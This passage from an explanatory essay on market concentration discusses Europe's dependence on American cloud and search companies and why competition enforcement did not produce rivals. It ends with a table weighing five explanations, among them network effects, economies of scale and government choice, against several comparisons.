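Europe has independent regulators and strict platform rules, but it still relies on American companies for cloud computing and search. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share had fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15%. Google still handles about nine in ten European searches, despite the European Commission's multibillion-euro fines in 2017 and 2018.

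The French phone market helps explain the difference. Free needed a licence, which the government could grant, and its network had to serve only France. No law kept European companies out of web search, so removing legal barriers could not produce a rival, which would have needed money, data and a way to get people to try it. European regulators might have done better if they had been able to require data sharing and interoperability earlier, but the Digital Markets Act's duties have applied only since March 2024. Europe's experience is therefore good evidence that ordinary competition enforcement was not enough, but it is too soon to tell whether the new rules are.

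### Which explanations fit

A comparison can support an explanation without proving it, and several explanations can be right at once. In the table, "conflicts" means that the comparison counts against the explanation as the main cause, and "silent" means that it does not test the explanation. "Weaker states" means only lost capacity, while "government choice" includes help for large firms. The second column covers the larger American rise, because the rise that both regions share fits economies of scale well.

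| Explanation | US companies over a century | Larger rise in the US than in Europe | Differences between industries | China's platforms | Europe's dependence on US firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation with weaker states | conflicts | fits | silent | conflicts | conflicts |
| Network effects | silent | silent | silent | fits | fits |
| Costs of scale | fits | conflicts | fits | silent | fits |
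| Firms' conduct | silent | fits | conflicts | fits | silent |
| Government choice | conflicts | fits | silent | fits | conflicts |
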